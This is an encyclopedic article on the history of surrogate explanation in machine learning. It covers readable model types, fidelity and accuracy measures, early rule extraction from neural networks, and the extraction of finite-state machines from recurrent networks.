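# Explaining opaque AI models with simpler ones: the history of surrogate explanation

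## Self-explanatory models and how one model can stand in for another

Surrogate explanation is a way of explaining an AI model whose workings people cannot follow. A developer fits a much simpler model to imitate the opaque one, then studies the simpler model instead. *Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes this surrogate model as "often a decision tree or rule list". The practice is nearly forty years old. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first method for turning a trained neural network into if-then rules to 1988.

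Everything that followed raises the same question: how much does a person who has understood the imitation know about the original? A good imitation at least lets its reader predict what the original will do. Whether it also shows why is much less certain, and some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should not rest on explanations of this kind at all. (Engineers also use the word "surrogate", for a fast emulator of a slow simulation. Nobody needs to be able to read one of those.)

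### Models a person can read

A self-explanatory model is one whose workings a person can follow by reading it. Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020), reporting on a draft from the US standards agency NIST, uses the near-identical term "self-explainable models" for models that serve as their own explanation. Four kinds of self-explanatory model recur in this history.

The linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

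$$f(x)=\beta+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n$$

A weight in a linear model is the amount the output changes when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, a philosopher's study of why simple models are readable, points out that this amount is the same everywhere, so knowing how a linear model behaves at one point is enough to know how it behaves at every point. The model gets harder to read as the number of inputs grows, and its weights can mislead when inputs are correlated. If income and savings rise and fall together, the fitting procedure can put the weight on either one with little effect on the predictions, and a slightly different sample may shift it to the other. Teaching notes from Bowdoin College describe an experiment on this sort of instability that used 500 resampled versions of one dataset. None of the four variables that an original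 regression had picked out as important came up in more than 60% of the resamples.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions, each usually about a single input. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives the example of START, a tree that emergency crews memorise and apply in seconds to find the most urgent casualties. The reader follows one path from the first question to an answer and can ignore any input that no question mentions, so a small tree stays readable even when the dataset has hundreds of columns. A tree becomes unreadable when it grows too large. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, ran a standard tree-growing algorithm called C4.5 on several tasks. Its trees averaged seven questions for recognising promoters, a kind of DNA sequence, but 153 for spotting stretches of DNA that code for proteins, which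 is too many to keep in mind.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader checks in order, stopping at the first that applies. For example, if a loan applicant missed a payment this year, refuse; otherwise, if income is more than three times the repayment, approve; otherwise, refuse. Long lists are harder to understand than they look. Rule twenty may be as short as rule one, but it applies only when none of the previous nineteen do, so the reader needs to know all nineteen to understand which cases it covers. Researchers usually measure readability by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

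The generalised additive model keeps the sum of the linear model but replaces each weight with a curve:

$$f(x)=\alpha+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Bau's illustration predicts a person's income from the year, their age and their education. The reader can look at three plots, one for each input, and see, for example, whether earnings level off late in life. Because the model adds these single-input curves together, it cannot represent one input changing the effect of another, such as education raising income more at forty than at twenty-five. A developer can add a term for a pair of inputs and plot it as a surface, but a term for three inputs cannot be plotted this way.

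All four stop being self-explanatory when their inputs are raw pixels. Bau limits trees and additive models to problems with few inputs, each of which people understand, but a photograph has many pixels, and a single pixel means little to people. Anyone can check whether "pixel 20,417 is brighter than 0.6", but that condition explains nothing. Even when people can read a model, they gain only limited understanding. Räz separates understanding what function a model computes from understanding whether that function matches anything in the world, so someone can understand exactly what a five-line rule list computes without knowing that the list is wrong.

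### Networks and ensembles

A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit takes the outputs $a_j$ of the units before it, weights them, adds a constant, and passes the total through a squashing function, for example

$$a_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-net_i}},\qquad net_i=\sum_j w_{ij}a_j+\theta_i$$

Craven gives several reasons why a network is hard to understand even though each of these weights is as plain as a weight in a linear model. There are too many weights; even the networks for the protein-coding task, which were tiny by present standards, had 2,641 parameters each. The effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so no weight means much in isolation. The units between input and output rarely stand for anything a person would recognise, because a meaningful feature of the problem tends to be spread across many units and each unit plays a part in many features.

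Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, observes that anyone with the file can examine every number in such a model, and prefers the term "epistemic opacity" for the lack of understanding that remains. Other models are opaque because their owners withhold the parameters.

Ensembles are opaque for a different reason. An ensemble combines the outputs of separately trained models by weighting or voting, and a random forest is an ensemble of decision trees. Any single tree may be readable, but to explain one decision of a hundred-tree forest, a person would have to follow a hundred paths and tally the results, then do it again for the next case. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman, the statistician who devised random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but rated them only good predictors, while he gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

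Developers accept opaque models because they can predict more accurately than self-explanatory ones. On Craven's heart-disease data, the neural networks classified 84.5% of patients correctly, while the C4.5 decision trees classified 74.6% correctly.

### The surrogate recipe

Building a surrogate takes five steps, which Politecnico di Torino (2024) teaches in roughly this form:

1. Choose a set of inputs. The data that trained the opaque model will do, and so will new data that resembles it.
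2. Run the opaque model on every input and record its outputs.
3. Pick a readable type of model and fit it to those pairs, treating the recorded outputs as the right answers.
4. Measure how closely the surrogate's outputs match the opaque model's.
5. Read the surrogate.

The surrogate's training data doesn't include the true answers, so a surrogate for a lending model is trained to predict which applicants the model approves, not which of them repay.

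Steps 3 and 4 can conflict, since a surrogate simple enough to read may be too simple to follow the original closely. A global surrogate imitates the opaque model over its whole range of inputs. A local surrogate can ease the conflict by imitating the model only in the neighbourhood of one input, where even a complicated model may behave simply. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, treat the size of that neighbourhood, which they call coverage, as a third quantity to trade against simplicity and closeness of match. An accurate, readable surrogate is easy to find for a small enough neighbourhood, but it applies to almost no inputs.

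The region also affects what the surrogate appears to show. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose one point to explain, and drew circles of different sizes around it. From inside each circle they sampled 2,000 points, labelled them with the network, and fitted a simple linear classifier. The coefficient of the first feature was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones. A user asking whether increasing that feature pushes the network towards a given class would therefore get opposite answers depending on a radius that somebody else had set. Both answers are valid, because each summarises a different part of the network's behaviour. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) therefore treats the choice of neighbourhood as part of the meaning of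 the explanation.

### Asking the model or opening it

The recipe needs only the opaque model's outputs, while other methods use its internal structure. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, introduced the names researchers still use for the two approaches. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and describe its outputs in terms of its inputs. Decompositional methods work out rules for each unit inside the network and then chain them together from input to output. A third, hybrid class, called eclectic methods, examines the units but produces rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

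An example in Craven's thesis is small enough to work through both ways, by reading the weights and by testing the inputs. A single unit has five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9. It answers yes when the total is above zero. Inputs 1 and 2 together add 10, which brings the total to 1, so the answer is yes as long as input 5 is off. This gives the rule "if 1 and 2 and not 5, then yes". The same arithmetic gives "1 and 3 and not 5" and "1 and 2 and 3". A pedagogical method ignores the weights, tries all 32 combinations of inputs, finds that eight of them get a yes, and arrives at the same three rules.

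The two approaches differ on larger networks. The number of possible input combinations doubles with each extra binary input, reaching about 18 billion billion at 64 inputs, so a pedagogical method has to choose which ones to try. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying the network in this way. Decompositional methods don't have to choose which inputs to try, but they need access to the weights. If those are withheld, an outsider can only query the model. Decompositional methods also generally assume that each internal unit ends up either on or off. When units settle somewhere in between, the chained rules are also approximate.

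The 1995 taxonomy has five dimensions: how far a method looks into the network, the form of the rules, whether the method works on any network or only on specially trained ones, how much computation it takes, and the quality of the result. Quality covers comprehensibility, consistency (whether retraining the network leads to rules that give the same predictions), accuracy and fidelity. Craven calls pedagogical methods "global" and decompositional ones "local", which is unrelated to the modern sense of those words.

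### Fidelity and accuracy

Write $f$ for the opaque model, $g$ for the surrogate and $y_i$ for the true answer in case $i$. Over $n$ cases,

$$\text{fidelity}(g)=\frac{\text{number of cases where } g(x_i)=f(x_i)}{n}$$

$$\text{accuracy}(g)=\frac{\text{number of cases where } g(x_i)=y_i}{n}$$

Craven computes both on real cases held back from the fitting, so the scores reflect how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

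Suppose a lender tests an opaque model and two candidate surrogates on ten past applicants, knowing which repaid. Y in the first row means the applicant repaid; in the other rows it means the model approves the loan.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right | Agrees with opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | | |
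| Opaque model | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | N | N | N | 8 | |
| Surrogate A | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | N | N | N | 7 | 9 |
| Surrogate B | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N | N | 9 | 9 |

The opaque model is right on eight of the ten applicants, and each surrogate agrees with it on nine, a fidelity of 90%. Surrogate A disagrees with it on applicant 1, where the opaque model was right, so A gets only seven right. Surrogate B disagrees with it on applicant 7, where the opaque model was wrong. Because the answers are yes or no, B must be right on that applicant, so it gets nine right. In general, for yes-or-no answers, if the opaque model is right on $a$ cases and the surrogate disagrees with it on $d$ cases, $k$ of which the opaque model got wrong, the surrogate is right on $a+2k-d$ cases.

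Which model is better depends on its use. B makes better lending decisions, but A is more useful to an auditor looking for the opaque model's mistakes, because it reproduces both of them and B reproduces only one.

A single fidelity percentage can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If a model approves 95 applicants in 100, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% but is useless for understanding refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes work that addresses this by computing fidelity separately for each class.

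For numerical outputs the usual measure of fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the opaque model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2(f,g)=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of the opaque model's outputs, and a perfect match scores 1. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs, and the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data 0.78. So the surrogate matched the network well but predicted costs less accurately than the directly fitted linear model. The surrogate left out whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model.

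A surrogate's fidelity can even stay the same while it goes from being less accurate than the model it imitates to being more accurate. Eshbaugh trained another network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 in that range, and about the same among the top tenth of incomes, which the network had never seen. The network's predictions were clearly more accurate than the surrogate's within the range it was trained on, but less accurate among the highest incomes.

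### The same answers for different reasons

Both measures compare only outputs. Suppose that in the lender's records, all the low-income applicants live in two postcodes, and no other applicants live there. The opaque model refuses people by postcode, but a surrogate tree fitted to those records refuses them by income. The tree's fidelity is 100%, yet it gives readers a false account of why the lender refused people, and they may miss that the lender is discriminating by neighbourhood. A low-income applicant from a third postcode would expose the difference, but whether the test includes such a person depends on the inputs chosen in the first step of the recipe.

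NIST (2021) asks that explanations "correctly reflect the system's process for generating the output", a standard that this tree fails. Researchers have tried to measure agreement in reasons as well. One approach, which *s-LIME* (2022) sets out, needs a list of the features that really matter to the opaque model, $F_f$, to compare with the features that the surrogate presents as important, $F_g$:

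$$\text{recall}=\frac{|F_f\cap F_g|}{|F_f|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|F_f\cap F_g|}{|F_g|}$$

If the model relies on income, debt and postcode while the surrogate points to income and age, recall is one third and precision one half. Calculating these scores requires a list of the features the model relies on, which is hard to get for an opaque model, and a researcher who already has it has little need of a surrogate. Tests of this kind therefore mostly take a readable model and treat it as opaque.

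*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes a measure called internal fidelity, which compares the surrogate's feature attributions with those of the opaque model. Feature attributions are scores for how much each input contributed to an output. But the opaque model's attributions have to come from another explanation method, and if that method is wrong about the model, a surrogate can match its scores and be wrong in the same way.

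## 1988 to 1995: reading rules out of a network's weights and states

Rule extraction began as an attempt to give neural networks the ability to explain their conclusions, which expert systems already had. An expert system, the dominant kind of applied AI program in the 1980s, has a rule base, which is a collection of if-then statements that usually come from a human specialist, and an inference engine, which applies them to the facts of a case. Researchers at Stanford built one called MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. When prompted for information, the doctor could type "why", and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. This explanation didn't require a second model, because the printed rule was the one the program was using.

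The printed rules explained less than they appeared to. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey found that they left out much of what the designers knew, including why conditions came in a particular order and which medical facts justified a rule. For example, one rule says not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but a doctor who asks why sees only the age limit.

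Still, the doctor could see which facts had led to the advice, while a neural network offered no comparable explanation. In their 1991 conference paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik call it "all but impossible" to determine why a trained network makes a particular decision.

### Gallant's expert system without rules

One large advantage of networks was that nobody had to write the rules. Gallant's patent *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, dating from 1985, describes rule-writing as the hardest and most expensive part of building an expert system, partly because specialists often struggle to put what they know into rules. Gallant's alternative, MACIE (Matrix Controlled Inference Engine), stores its knowledge as a table of whole numbers, which are the weights of a small network trained on past cases.

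MACIE codes each fact $x_j$ about a case as +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if it is unknown. For each possible conclusion it calculates

$$K=w_0+\sum_{\text{known}} w_jx_j,\qquad U=\sum_{\text{unknown}}|w_j|$$

$K$ is the total so far, including a constant $w_0$, and $U$ is the most that the missing facts could add or take away. If $|K|$ is greater than $U$, the missing facts cannot change the sign of the total, so the conclusion is already settled as true if $K$ is positive and false if it is negative.

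Suppose the conclusion "prescribe the drug" has a constant of −1 and weights of 5 for an infection, −4 for an allergy, 2 for a fever and 1 for being overweight. The doctor has entered only that the patient has the infection. $K$ is −1 + 5 = 4 and $U$ is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the unknown facts could still change the answer. MACIE asks about the allergy because it has the largest weight, in absolute value, of the unknown facts. The patient has no allergy, which adds 4 to $K$. Now $K$ is 8 and $U$ is 3, so the answer is yes whether or not the patient has a fever or is overweight.

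To justify the answer, MACIE takes the known facts that pushed the total towards it, heaviest first, until they outweigh everything left over. It prints them as the rule "If the patient has the infection and no allergy, prescribe the drug." Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, finds it "amusing" that MACIE justifies its answers with if-then rules when its knowledge base contains none.

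The printed rule correctly describes the weights, since any patient who meets both conditions gets the same answer. But MACIE may print a different rule for another patient, and it never lists all the rules, so its explanations are what we now call local.

The 1987 paper tries the approach on an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. The system has to choose between eight faults and normal operation using eight gauges, each wrong between 5% and 25% of the time. An obvious hand-written rule, "if the hydrogen gauges show a problem, there is a hydrogen problem", would ignore the other gauges that a hydrogen failure affects. The trained network diagnoses a hydrogen problem even when both hydrogen gauges look normal, if the other readings fit the pattern. It scored about 810 out of 1,000 on noisy test cases that gave extra weight to the more serious faults, compared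 with 513 for always choosing the most common answer.

Gallant published a fuller account for computer scientists in 1988. That year Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, of the Japanese telecoms company NTT, presented a medical diagnosis system that also used a neural network as its knowledge base. To find rules that described the network in general, not only its answer for one patient, they searched for combinations of symptoms that were enough to produce a diagnosis. To keep the search manageable, they limited how many conditions a rule could have.

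### Searching through the links

Towell and Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, called the simplest method of extracting rules from weights SUBSET, and cited Saito and Nakano's paper as one of the fuller explanations of it. SUBSET is decompositional. For each unit, it looks for sets of incoming links whose weights guarantee that the unit switches on, and turns each set into a rule, as in the five-input example from Craven's thesis.

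Like most decompositional methods, SUBSET assumes that every unit ends up either on or off. It also assumes that training hasn't changed what the units stand for, so that its rules can refer to them by meaningful names.

Even where both assumptions hold, the search soon becomes infeasible because the number of subsets doubles with each extra link. Towell and Shavlik's DNA data consisted of strands 57 letters long. A network with a separate input for each of the four possible letters at each position would have 228 inputs, and a unit connected to all of them has more than $10^{68}$ subsets. SUBSET's inefficient search is only part of the problem, since theorists later proved that extracting the most compact rules from a network is computationally hard in general. Shortcuts such as Saito and Nakano's limit make the search feasible but lose some accuracy.

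The output is also hard to read. If a unit switches on whenever any five of ten equally weighted inputs are on, SUBSET produces 252 separate rules, one for each choice of five. A reader could read dozens of them before noticing the pattern.

### N-of-M rules

Towell and Shavlik noticed that patterns of this kind were common in the rules SUBSET produced and designed an algorithm to look for them directly. An N-of-M rule has the form "if at least N of these M conditions are true". Ordinary rules are special cases, since every condition has to hold when N equals M, and any one is enough when N is 1.

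Their example is a unit Z with seven incoming links, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights close to 6, and the other four have weights close to 1. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Group links with similar weights. The grouping stops when no two groups are within 0.25 of each other, which leaves two groups here.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight: 6.1 for A, C and F, and 1.1 for B, D, E and G.
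3. Remove any group that can't affect whether the unit switches on. With only one of A, C and F on, all four light links together bring the total to 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is still below 10.9. With two of A, C and F on, the total is 12.2 without any help. The light links therefore never matter, and the algorithm deletes them. In less clear-cut cases it goes through the training examples and removes any group that none of them needs for a correct answer.
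4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps have changed the totals and the rules will treat every unit as fully on or off.
5. Write down what remains as a weighted rule: Z is on if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are true) is greater than 10.9.
6. Remove the weights and threshold where possible. One true condition gives 6.1, which isn't enough, and two give 12.2, which is. The rule becomes "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z".

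SUBSET would have needed three rules for the same unit: A and C, A and F, and C and F. The saving is much greater for larger groups. The algorithm also avoids SUBSET's combinatorial search because it treats the links in a group as interchangeable.

Towell and Shavlik used the N-of-M algorithm as the last stage of a longer process. The first stage, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), turns a specialist's rough rules into a network. Each unit stands for a condition or conclusion in the rules. Links with large weights represent the dependencies between them, and links with small weights leave room for corrections. Before training, the network gives exactly the same answers as the rules. Training on real examples then adjusts the weights, and the algorithm turns the trained network back into rules, which should be better than the original ones.

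### What the DNA tests found

The tests covered two problems from molecular biology, recognising promoters and finding splice junctions, which are the points where a cell cuts out genetic material it doesn't use. The specialists' original rules classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly.

Towell and Shavlik used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the examples into ten parts, trained on eight, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the other, rotating until each part had served as the test set. They repeated this eleven times and averaged the results. The comparison included SUBSET with search shortcuts, the networks themselves, and EITHER, a program that edits the original rules directly without a network. They ran EITHER only on promoters.

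The N-of-M rules made fewer errors than EITHER's or SUBSET's rules on examples that none of the systems had seen in training. The advantage over SUBSET was statistically significant for both problems. The N-of-M rules were at least as accurate as the networks they came from, while SUBSET's rules were significantly less accurate than their networks. In earlier tests, the N-of-M rules had been more accurate than the networks. Towell and Shavlik suspected that the networks were overfitting, or learning quirks of the training examples, and that grouping and deleting links removed some of those quirks. Consistent with their suspicion, when they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant.

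These results measure accuracy, not fidelity, so they don't show how often the rules and the network classify a strand of DNA the same way. If the extraction removes the network's quirks, the rules, like the lender's surrogate B, are better at the task but less useful for finding the original model's mistakes.

The rules were also only partly readable. They replaced a network of about 3,000 links with roughly a dozen lines, but several units could not be reduced to N-of-M form and kept their weights. One rule counts the matches between a strand and each of four patterns, multiplies the counts by 4, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and checks whether the total is more than 10. Towell and Shavlik admit that their table of rules is "somewhat murky", but note that biologists already used similar weighted tables.

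The specialists' original rules required every letter in a pattern to match, while the extracted rules allowed partial matches and showed which letters mattered most. The network had also learned to ignore a large part of the original rules, including every rule about the shape of the DNA. EITHER dropped the same rules, so Towell and Shavlik concluded that the deletion reflected the data rather than a side effect of their method. But both programs learned from the same examples, so their agreement is better evidence about those strands than about promoters in general.

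The method worked only on networks that KBANN had built. An ordinary network starts from random weights, so its units have no names, and a rule such as "if 2 of {unit 7, unit 12, unit 30}" still leaves those units to be explained. Its weights also may not fall into neat groups, and its units may not end up fully on or off. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer matched weights to rules differently. They worked out a template of the weights a unit would have if it computed a given logical expression exactly, then looked for the expression whose template best fitted the unit's real weights. This replaces the grouping step but doesn't name the units. Researchers nonetheless kept returning to these rules, usually under the name M-of-N. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) applies them to much larger image-recognition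 networks, one layer at a time.

### Proving that a rule holds

Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis, published in 1995, takes a proposed rule and tries to prove that the network obeys it. The method doesn't need the network's units to be named or to be fully on or off.

The method gives every unit a range of possible values. To test a rule, it sets the input ranges to match the rule's conditions and the output range to the opposite of the rule's conclusion. Then it works through the network in both directions, narrowing each range to the values that are compatible with the others. If a range ends up empty, no input can meet the conditions and still produce the opposite conclusion, which proves the rule.

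The example is again Craven's five-input unit, which has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a constant of −9, and answers yes when the total is above zero. The rule to check is "if 1 and 2 and not 5, then yes". Inputs 3 and 4 can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total lies between 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 and 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5. A no would require a total of zero or less, which is outside that range, so the rule is proved without trying any inputs.

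The shorter rule "if 1 and 2, then yes" also leaves input 5 free. The total can now be anywhere from −3 to 5, so a no is possible. Working backwards from a no narrows the range of input 5, because the total can be zero or less only if input 5 is at least 0.25. In a network with several layers, that smaller range would then narrow others. Here the process stops without a contradiction. The rule is false, because turning on only inputs 1, 2 and 5 gives a total of −3.

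A proof of this kind is stronger than a fidelity score, which depends on the cases in the test set. But the method can fail to prove rules that are true, because it keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't capture how the units vary together. If two hidden units are never on at the same time, the ranges may still allow both to be on, and this false combination can prevent the contradiction required for the proof. Somebody also has to propose the rules. A developer might start from one training example and widen its conditions as long as the proof still succeeds, but this may produce many narrow rules.

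### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

The methods so far deal with networks that take all their inputs at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates after each symbol. If-then rules are awkward for describing such a network, because the effect of a symbol depends on everything that came before it.

A finite-state machine is a more natural target. It has a fixed number of states, and each symbol it reads either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. The machine starts in the "even" state, switches states on every 1, stays put on every 0, and accepts the string if it finishes in "even". A person can draw a small machine like this as a diagram and trace its steps.

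In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), Giles, Miller and colleagues trained recurrent networks to tell which strings belonged to a language, then extracted finite-state machines from them. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1. They divided that range into $q$ equal parts, which divides the states of a network with $N$ units into $q^N$ regions, or 64 for six units and $q=2$. Each region that the network reached became a state of the machine. From each state, they fed in each possible symbol and drew an arrow to the region the network moved to. A standard algorithm then merged states that could be combined without changing the machine's answers.

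Different values of $q$ can give different machines, so Giles and colleagues repeated the extraction with several values of $q$ and several networks, and chose the small machine that came up most often. For their main test, a program generated a random language that needs ten states and hid it from them. They trained four networks on 1,000 labelled strings, three of which learned the task. A ten-state machine came up repeatedly in the extractions, so they chose it. When they then looked at the hidden language, the machine matched it exactly.

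On all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, the networks usually made errors on less than 1%, while the extracted machine made none. As with the DNA rules, the simpler model was more accurate than the network it came from. Giles and colleagues suggested using the network to find the machine, which can then work without it. Their disagreement is useful for that purpose, but it makes the machine a less faithful account of the network.

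### Fool's gold

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that such machines could be illusions. He started from the theory of finite-state machines, in which two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Dividing the network's numbers into regions ignores this definition, because it treats two situations as the same when their numbers are close at that moment.

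Numbers that start close together don't always stay close. One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number and drops anything before the decimal point. An observer writes A, B or C depending on whether the number is in the bottom, middle or top third of the range from 0 to 1. Starting from 0.300, the numbers are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, and the observer writes ABABCBABC. Starting from 0.301, the first eight letters are the same, but the ninth number is 0.056, so the ninth letter is A. A machine that treats 0.300 and 0.301 as one state can't predict that letter. Dividing the range into smaller regions, each treated as one state, only delays the problem, because each doubling also doubles the gap between the numbers.

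Kolen showed that a recurrent network can behave in the same way. He built one with three state units and started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of one another. The points moved together at first, but by the seventh step they lay on both sides of the line that separates the network's two outputs, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole area that the network's state can occupy. A machine extracted from such a network would seem to move at random to one of two next states, even though the network is deterministic.

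The other objection is about who draws the regions. Imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. If the wheel turns 50 degrees between looks and the dot starts 5 degrees into the right-hand side, the record is

$$rrrr\,llll\;\;rrr\,llll\;\;rrr\,llll\;\;rrrr\,lll\;\;rrrr\,lll$$

and then it repeats. Each turn of the wheel gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs never differ by more than one. A slower wheel gives longer runs, but they still match to within one.

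Kolen then considers the language of all the records that wheels of different speeds can produce. To recognise it, a machine must count the r's and check that there are about as many l's. The runs can be any length, so no fixed number of states is enough. The machine needs a stack, a memory that can keep growing, which makes the language context-free.

Now the observer divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l. Each turn gives three runs whose lengths differ by at most one. A single stack is no longer enough, because checking the c's against the r's uses up the stored count before the l's arrive. The language is now context-sensitive, a more complex class, even though the wheel is the same. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a system look equivalent to a finite-state machine.

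The example proves a little less than that. It depends on collecting records from wheels turning at many speeds, while an extraction usually concerns one network. The wheel that turns 50 degrees at a time repeats itself every 36 looks, and a finite-state machine with 36 states reproduces its record perfectly. The observer also doesn't choose the output of a network that classifies strings, since the network either accepts or rejects each one. But Giles and colleagues did have to choose $q$, which determined the internal regions. Most of the larger machines they got from other values of $q$ had more than 100 states and resembled none of the others.

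Kolen accepted extraction as a way to design a finite-state machine, where the developer discards the network afterwards and its inner workings don't matter. He was less impressed by researchers who forced their networks to have clearly separated states. He pointed out that computer scientists already had efficient algorithms for learning the languages that finite-state machines recognize, such as one that Dana Angluin had published in 1987.

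### Letting the network's answers draw the regions

A later reply was based on Angluin's algorithm, L\*, which learns a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the algorithm needs a counterexample, a string that the machine misclassifies. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used a trained network to provide the answers.

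The first kind of question is easy to answer by running the network on the string. For the second, Weiss and colleagues keep a rough map of the network's internal states, which starts as a single region. They compare L\*'s proposed machine with the one the map implies. When the two disagree about a string, they run the network on it. If the proposed machine was wrong, they return the string to L\* as a counterexample. If the map was wrong, they split one of its regions, deliberately into more than two parts the first time and into two after that. A region therefore divides only when the network has treated two situations inside it differently, which is much closer to the definition of a state that Kolen accused earlier researchers of ignoring.

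The method works well on networks that have learned simple languages. On the Tomita languages, seven small languages used as a standard test, it recovered the right machine in under two seconds each time. On networks trained on random ten-state languages, the extracted machines agreed with the network on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The older approach of dividing each unit's range in two couldn't finish in 1,000 seconds on the same networks. It divided even the smallest network's state space into $2^{50}$ regions, and the partial machines it extracted in that time often had more than 60,000 states.

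Extraction also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, comparing the network with the surrogate extracted from it revealed strings that the network wrongly accepted, such as "5x.nem", which has no @ sign.

But the extraction produced no usable explanation of the email network as a whole. It ran out of time after proposing a 134-state machine that did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent". Even when the map and the machine agree completely, either may not match the network on every string. In one experiment they agreed too soon, on a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

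Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoid the second kind of question. They run the network on a few hundred short strings and build a tree that records its output for every string and every beginning of a string. They then merge two points in the tree if the network's outputs there are the same and its internal states are nearly the same. Merging creates loops, so the resulting machine can handle strings outside the sample. With 300 strings, the method found the correct machine for six of the Tomita languages every time. For the seventh, it averaged 99.6% accuracy and was exactly right in three runs out of five, compared with 57% accuracy for a method that only clustered the internal states.

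Like the early methods, this one relies on closeness between states, so Kolen's point about divergence applies to it. Merrill and Tsilivis respond with a theoretical argument that, as training continues, a simple recurrent network's units tend to move towards their extreme values of −1 and 1. At the extremes, the network has only a finite number of possible states, and two states that are close enough together must be the same one. Their experiments fit this account. For one language, the network's accuracy was already perfect after two passes through the data, but the method needed far fewer strings to extract the correct machine after 20. These networks apparently didn't diverge in the way Kolen described, though other networks can.

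The method still depends on an observer, who must choose how close two states have to be before they are merged. With a very loose threshold, it merged so many states that the machine for one language accepted only the empty string. All the networks in these experiments had also learned their languages perfectly, so any machine that matched the language also matched the network. The results therefore can't show whether state merging would reproduce a network's mistakes. The languages needed at most four states. Merrill and Tsilivis expect the method to work less well on more elaborate recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which can learn to count, because a finite-state machine can only approximate a network that keeps a running total.

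## 1994 to 2004: growing a decision tree by questioning the network

In 1994, Craven and Shavlik used a network's answers to learn a simpler model of it, for networks that take all their inputs at once. Weiss and colleagues later followed a similar approach to learn a state machine from a network's answers.

Craven and Shavlik treated rule extraction as an ordinary learning problem, whereas most earlier researchers had treated it as a search through a network's links or through possible rules. A program that grows decision trees needs labelled examples, which are usually scarce. A heart-disease dataset, for instance, contains only as many patients as doctors have diagnosed. But when the program is learning the network's behaviour, the network can label any input, including an invented one, so the program never runs out of examples. Craven and Shavlik call the network an oracle, the term in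 learning theory for a source that answers a learner's questions.

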